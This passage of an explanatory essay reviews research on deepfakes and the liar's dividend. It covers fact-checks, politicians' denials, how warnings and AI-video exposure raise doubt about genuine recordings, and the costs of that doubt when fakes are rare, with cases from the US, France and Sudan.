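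This is encouraging, but there was very little liar's dividend for the fact-check to remove. Of the eight tests with written reports, this was the only one in which the denial's effect was not statistically significant. A fact-check might be less effective against a stronger denial, or one that the politician keeps repeating. It also has to reach people, and fewer than 2% of participants clicked on the extra resources about spotting fakes at the end of the survey.

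Fact-checkers also make mistakes. On October 19, 2026, the Oregon Journalism Project reported that a video showing Nafisa Fai, a candidate for chair of Washington County, in front of an upside-down American flag was a deepfake. The outlet retracted the story the next day. Its *Editor's Note, October 20* explains that a supporter of Fai's campaign had supplied a different video with the flag the right way up. The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake* (2026) describes the image that the outlet published as manipulated. Slager's opinion piece *Axios Whiffs as it Debunks Flag Claim with A.I. ‘Proof’* (2026) says Axios made a similar mistake.

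Whoever altered the flag, the episode resembles the riskier of Chesney and Citron's two routes, in which a fake contradicts the real evidence. The fake briefly misled journalists whose job was to check. Fai later won by 745 votes, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Oregon Democrat accused of campaigning in front of upside down flag wins*, but one close race is not enough to tell whether the false report helped her or the retraction hurt her.

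### When the video really is fake

People who tend to believe video may not believe an innocent politician who truthfully calls one fake. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake scandal videos seriously damaged an innocent politician's reputation, whether the forger had used AI or ordinary editing, but text-only fakes did not. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm and sometimes removed it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes research by Hameleers and colleagues using deepfakes of the US politician Nancy Pelosi and the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma. Viewers found the videos hard to believe but thought less of the politicians anyway. Fact-checks reduced belief further without repairing the reputations, although most of the harm faded within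 a week. If a video can hurt someone whom viewers believe to be innocent, persuading them that a real video is fake may not fully protect a guilty politician either.

### Denials outside the laboratory

In September 2025 President Trump said that a video of objects being thrown from an upstairs White House window had "got to be fake" because the windows were heavy and sealed shut. The Associated Press reported that his press team had seemed to confirm the video hours earlier. According to eWeek's *Trump Blames AI for Video His Staff Says Is Real*, the team had told reporters that the video showed a contractor doing maintenance. Trump added, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." He may not have known what his staff had said, and a video of routine maintenance would have done him little harm. So this is better evidence that politicians have noticed the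 strategy than that it works.

President Macron of France made a broader claim in October 2026, after riots in several French cities, that AI-generated images had shown events that never happened in France. Fabricated images of the unrest had circulated alongside real footage, but Macron didn't say which images he meant, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, so nobody can tell whether he was dismissing any real ones.

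## Whether doubt spreads to authentic content

Claims like Macron's give people a reason to doubt recordings of one event. Skepticism about recordings in general could grow because people hear warnings about AI fakes, or because they see so much AI-made video that real video starts to look suspicious too. The evidence about warnings is much better than the evidence about exposure.

### Warnings about deepfakes

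Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested warnings in two online experiments in 2020. For one of them, an actor played a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. The 1,396 participants watched either the real video or a deepfake version. Half of them watched the clip below a warning that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said.

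Participants later rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the video was fake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real video, so it made people more suspicious of both without helping them tell the two apart.

The other experiment used a real politician, the Republican Mitt Romney. In a clip from 2002, he promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position for a Republican. Among 1,925 people who knew his party, the warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also made their beliefs about his record less accurate, as they became 14 percentage points less likely to say that he had ever supported access to abortion.

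The share of people who neither agreed nor disagreed that the Romney clip was fake fell from 46% to 41% as more people wrongly decided it was fake, so the effect went beyond caution.

But the warning appeared directly above the clip, and participants may have taken it as a hint that the clip was fake, since websites usually have some reason to suspect a video they put a warning on. That may also explain why a warning made no clear difference in Köbis and colleagues' experiment, where participants already knew that half the clips were fake. Ternovski and colleagues concede that people normally hear about deepfakes from the news, often long before they watch a political video, and their experiments can't show how quickly the suspicion fades.

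Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, avoided this problem by separating the warning from the material people judged. In November 2023 they randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to three groups. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another watched a video on using the same tools to make a poem and picture about a car made of potatoes. The control group watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight headlines with pictures, half genuine and half AI-generated, and said whether each event had happened.

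The odds of calling a story false were 16% higher after the disinformation video than in the control group (p = .019). People called about half the stories false to begin with, so this is an increase of roughly four percentage points. The increase applied to genuine and fake stories alike. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people tell genuine stories from fake ones, was close to zero with or without the video (0.14 and 0.12).

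The art video had an effect of similar size (odds ratio 1.11), but chance could explain it. The effects of the two videos did not differ significantly either. So it is unclear whether the talk of disinformation mattered, or whether seeing what the tools can do is enough to make people suspicious.

Even the effect of the disinformation video is less certain than its p-value suggests. In that test, Tulin and colleagues treated more than 7,000 ratings as independent, although each participant gave eight. When they calculated one response bias score (c) per person, the average was −0.07 in the control group and −0.22 after the disinformation video, and the three groups did not differ significantly (p = .117). Comparing only the control and disinformation groups would give a p-value of about .06. The video probably made people slightly more suspicious, but the study needs repeating.

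### What extra suspicion costs

A small increase in suspicion can do a lot of damage when fakes are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 clips are fake and that viewers have a sensitivity of 0.5, about what Köbis and colleagues measured. If a warning moves their response bias from 0.5, a clear lean toward "real", to 0, the results change as follows:

| | c = 0.5 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught, out of 50 | 20 | 30 |
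| Real clips called fake, out of 950 | 215 | 381 |

These numbers come from the standard normal distribution. The share of fakes that viewers catch is the area below d′/2 − c, and the share of real clips they call fake is the area below −d′/2 − c. When c is 0.5, those points are −0.25 and −0.75, which give 40% and 23%. When c is 0, they are 0.25 and −0.25, which give 60% and 40%.

The warning catches about 10 more fakes but makes viewers wrongly doubt roughly 166 more real clips. The warning would be worthwhile only if missing a fake did about 17 times as much harm as doubting a real clip. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, at least 47% of clips would have to be fake for the warning to do more good than harm.

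The shift in this example is larger than the one in the Canadian study. With a shift of 0.15 from the same starting point, people would catch about 3 more fakes but mistake about 45 more real clips for fakes. Most of these extra mistakes don't show up in experiments that use equal numbers of fake and real items.

### Lessons in spotting fakes

Teaching people what to look for might improve their judgment rather than just make them suspicious. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans, who then judged 15 images, ten of them AI-generated.

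One lesson listed common errors in AI images, such as merged fingers, wrong shadows and incomprehensible text. Another added an example picture of each error. A game used the same pictures and gave players 30 seconds to click on each error. The remaining lessons, practice with feedback and an explanation of how image generators work, did not reliably help people catch fakes.

Geissler and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 600 new participants. The table shows both rounds, with d′ and c calculated from the group averages:

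| Lesson | Fakes caught (%) | Real images accepted (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| Written tips | 69 | 83 | 1.44 | 0.23 |
| Tips with pictures | 74 | 80 | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Game | 66 | 81 | 1.30 | 0.24 |
| None (repeat) | 68 | 83 | 1.45 | 0.24 |
| Written tips (repeat) | 80 | 78 | 1.60 | −0.04 |
| Tips with pictures (repeat) | 81 | 83 | 1.84 | 0.04 |
| Game (repeat) | 78 | 75 | 1.43 | −0.05 |

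Tips with pictures worked best. They improved people's ability to tell real images from fake ones (their sensitivity) in both rounds, though they also made people readier to call an image fake. In the repeat, people who played the game had no better sensitivity than people who had no lesson. They caught 9 percentage points more fakes but accepted about 9 points fewer real images.

Geissler and colleagues' tests don't establish their conclusion that lessons can improve detection without making people more skeptical of real images. They checked whether any change in acceptance of real images was smaller than 5 percentage points, but the results were too imprecise to tell. For tips with pictures, the first-round results are compatible with anything from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9.

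When fakes are rare, the lesson could be excellent or do more harm than good, depending on where in that range its effect falls. With 50 fakes among 1,000 images, the first round implies that people given tips with pictures would catch about 6 more fakes but doubt 38 more real images. The repeat implies that they would also catch about 6 more fakes but doubt only 2 more real images.

Training that shows people only fakes, as the tips and the game did, may make them more likely to doubt real images. Geissler and colleagues describe earlier research on AI-generated faces in which similar training made people call more images synthetic. The researchers suspected this happened because the training lacked real faces. Practice with feedback used equal numbers of real and fake images. It did not make people accept fewer real images in either round, but it also did not help them catch more fakes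 immediately afterwards.

The benefits also faded. Two weeks later, nobody who had taken a lesson in the first round was reliably better at catching fakes than people who had not. In the repeat, only people who had seen tips with pictures were still reliably better.

### Seeing AI videos

Watching AI videos might make people doubt real ones even if nobody warns them. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed 100 participants either AI-generated or human-made videos, then showed both groups human-made videos. The researchers had clearly disclosed which videos were AI-generated, but the group that had seen them still reported more doubt about the later videos and less confidence in their own judgments.

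If this result holds up, labeling AI videos will not be enough to protect trust in real ones. But the sample was small, and participants described their own doubts, which is weaker evidence than having them judge each video. The later videos were all real, so the experiment cannot show whether exposure made people suspicious of everything or better at noticing fakes. Someone who has just watched a series of AI videos also has good reason to expect more in the same session.

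Exposure may work partly by reminding people what AI can do, which would make it another form of warning. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), which analyzes viewers' eye movements, suggests that people watch videos differently as soon as they know videos can be fake. But eye movements don't show what viewers believe.

People with little faith in their ability to spot fakes may be especially prone to doubt. Reporterzy.info's *Deepfake Blurs Truth and Falsehood. Human Perception Research* (2025) describes two experiments by Liu, Wang and Luo with 1,826 participants. Those who rated their ability to recognize AI content as low were more likely to question news that mattered to them personally. According to the magazine, people who repeatedly failed to tell real from fake lost confidence and stopped trying to check.

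This makes overconfidence harder to correct, because showing people how often they are wrong might give them a more realistic view of their ability, but it might also make them more cynical about real news.

### How much of the doubt is due to AI?

People doubted true news before AI fakes were common. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants were good at telling true headlines from false ones, rating the true ones 1.12 SD more accurate on average. But they were slightly worse at accepting true headlines than at rejecting false ones, by 0.32 SD. Only two of the articles used AI to write the false headlines.

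This finding matters for interpreting the Canadian study, in which Tulin and colleagues suggest that years of warnings about AI and misinformation may have made even their control group lean slightly toward answering "fake". That lean was too small to distinguish from zero, and if it is real, it could have nothing to do with AI. However, existing skepticism can't explain why people in Ternovski and colleagues' experiments were more suspicious after a warning, because the researchers randomly assigned who saw it.

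The skepticism that Pfänder and Altay found also depends on how researchers choose false headlines. Most took them from fact-checking websites, and such stories may be unusually easy to reject. In three papers, researchers instead collected new headlines automatically from news outlets, then rated the headlines themselves or had fact-checkers do it. Participants in those studies were too ready to believe false news rather than too skeptical.

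Politics made a bigger difference than the average lean. Participants were 0.78 SD more skeptical of headlines that went against their own side, but no better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones. They showed no clear skepticism toward headlines that favored their side.

Some added doubt is also reasonable as fakes become more common. Tulin and colleagues say more skepticism may be desirable in a crisis, when false information is common, and may do good if it leads people to check what they see. Doubt about one recording need not turn into distrust of journalism, and the experiments on politicians' denials found no loss of trust in the media compared with when politicians stayed silent. But viewers who decide that a real video is fake have little reason to check it, and the warning about deepfakes led more people to decide that.

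### Doubt outside the laboratory

Supporters sometimes reject a recording that the person in it has endorsed. Ternovski and colleagues recount that in January 2021, Donald Trump shared a video on Twitter in which he conceded the 2020 election, and some of his supporters suggested it was a deepfake. This was not a liar's dividend, because Trump had posted the video himself.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) provides more systematic evidence from Sudan's civil war. It analyzed the most-liked comments on X posts about real and supposed deepfakes. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had generated a leaked recording of him and two other men. The recording was authentic, and of 105 comments, 91% rejected his claim and 2% accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang, while others thought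 he was a liar. The argument about AI's limits would probably be weaker today.

Commenters also mostly rejected an actual deepfake, a voice recording in which the army's leader, General al-Burhan, seemed to order an attack on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82% expressed distrust, but only about a tenth of the reasons given concerned AI or fakery. More often, commenters attacked the Israeli news presenter who had posted the recording. Some accepted it and defended what the general seemed to say. Mohamed concludes that people judged these recordings more by their politics and their opinion of the source than by skill at detecting AI.

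Comments are a rough guide to what viewers believe. People who comment may be more political than those who only watch, and Mohamed's "distrust" category includes people who objected to the post but believed the recording.

The clearest case of doubt about real footage concerns Hemedti, who leads the paramilitary force fighting Sudan's army. Early in the war, army supporters spread a rumor that he was dead and dismissed videos of him as AI-generated. Other versions of the rumor involved a twin or a humanoid robot. According to Mohamed, the Sudanese fact-checking organization Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumor of his death, and 47% thought the video was fake or were unsure.

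Some of these doubters may have thought they were seeing the twin rather than an AI fake. Actual deepfakes were also rare in Sudan, so exposure to them probably explains little of the doubt. Many people had a strong reason to want Hemedti dead, and the idea that AI could fake his appearances let them keep believing that he was.
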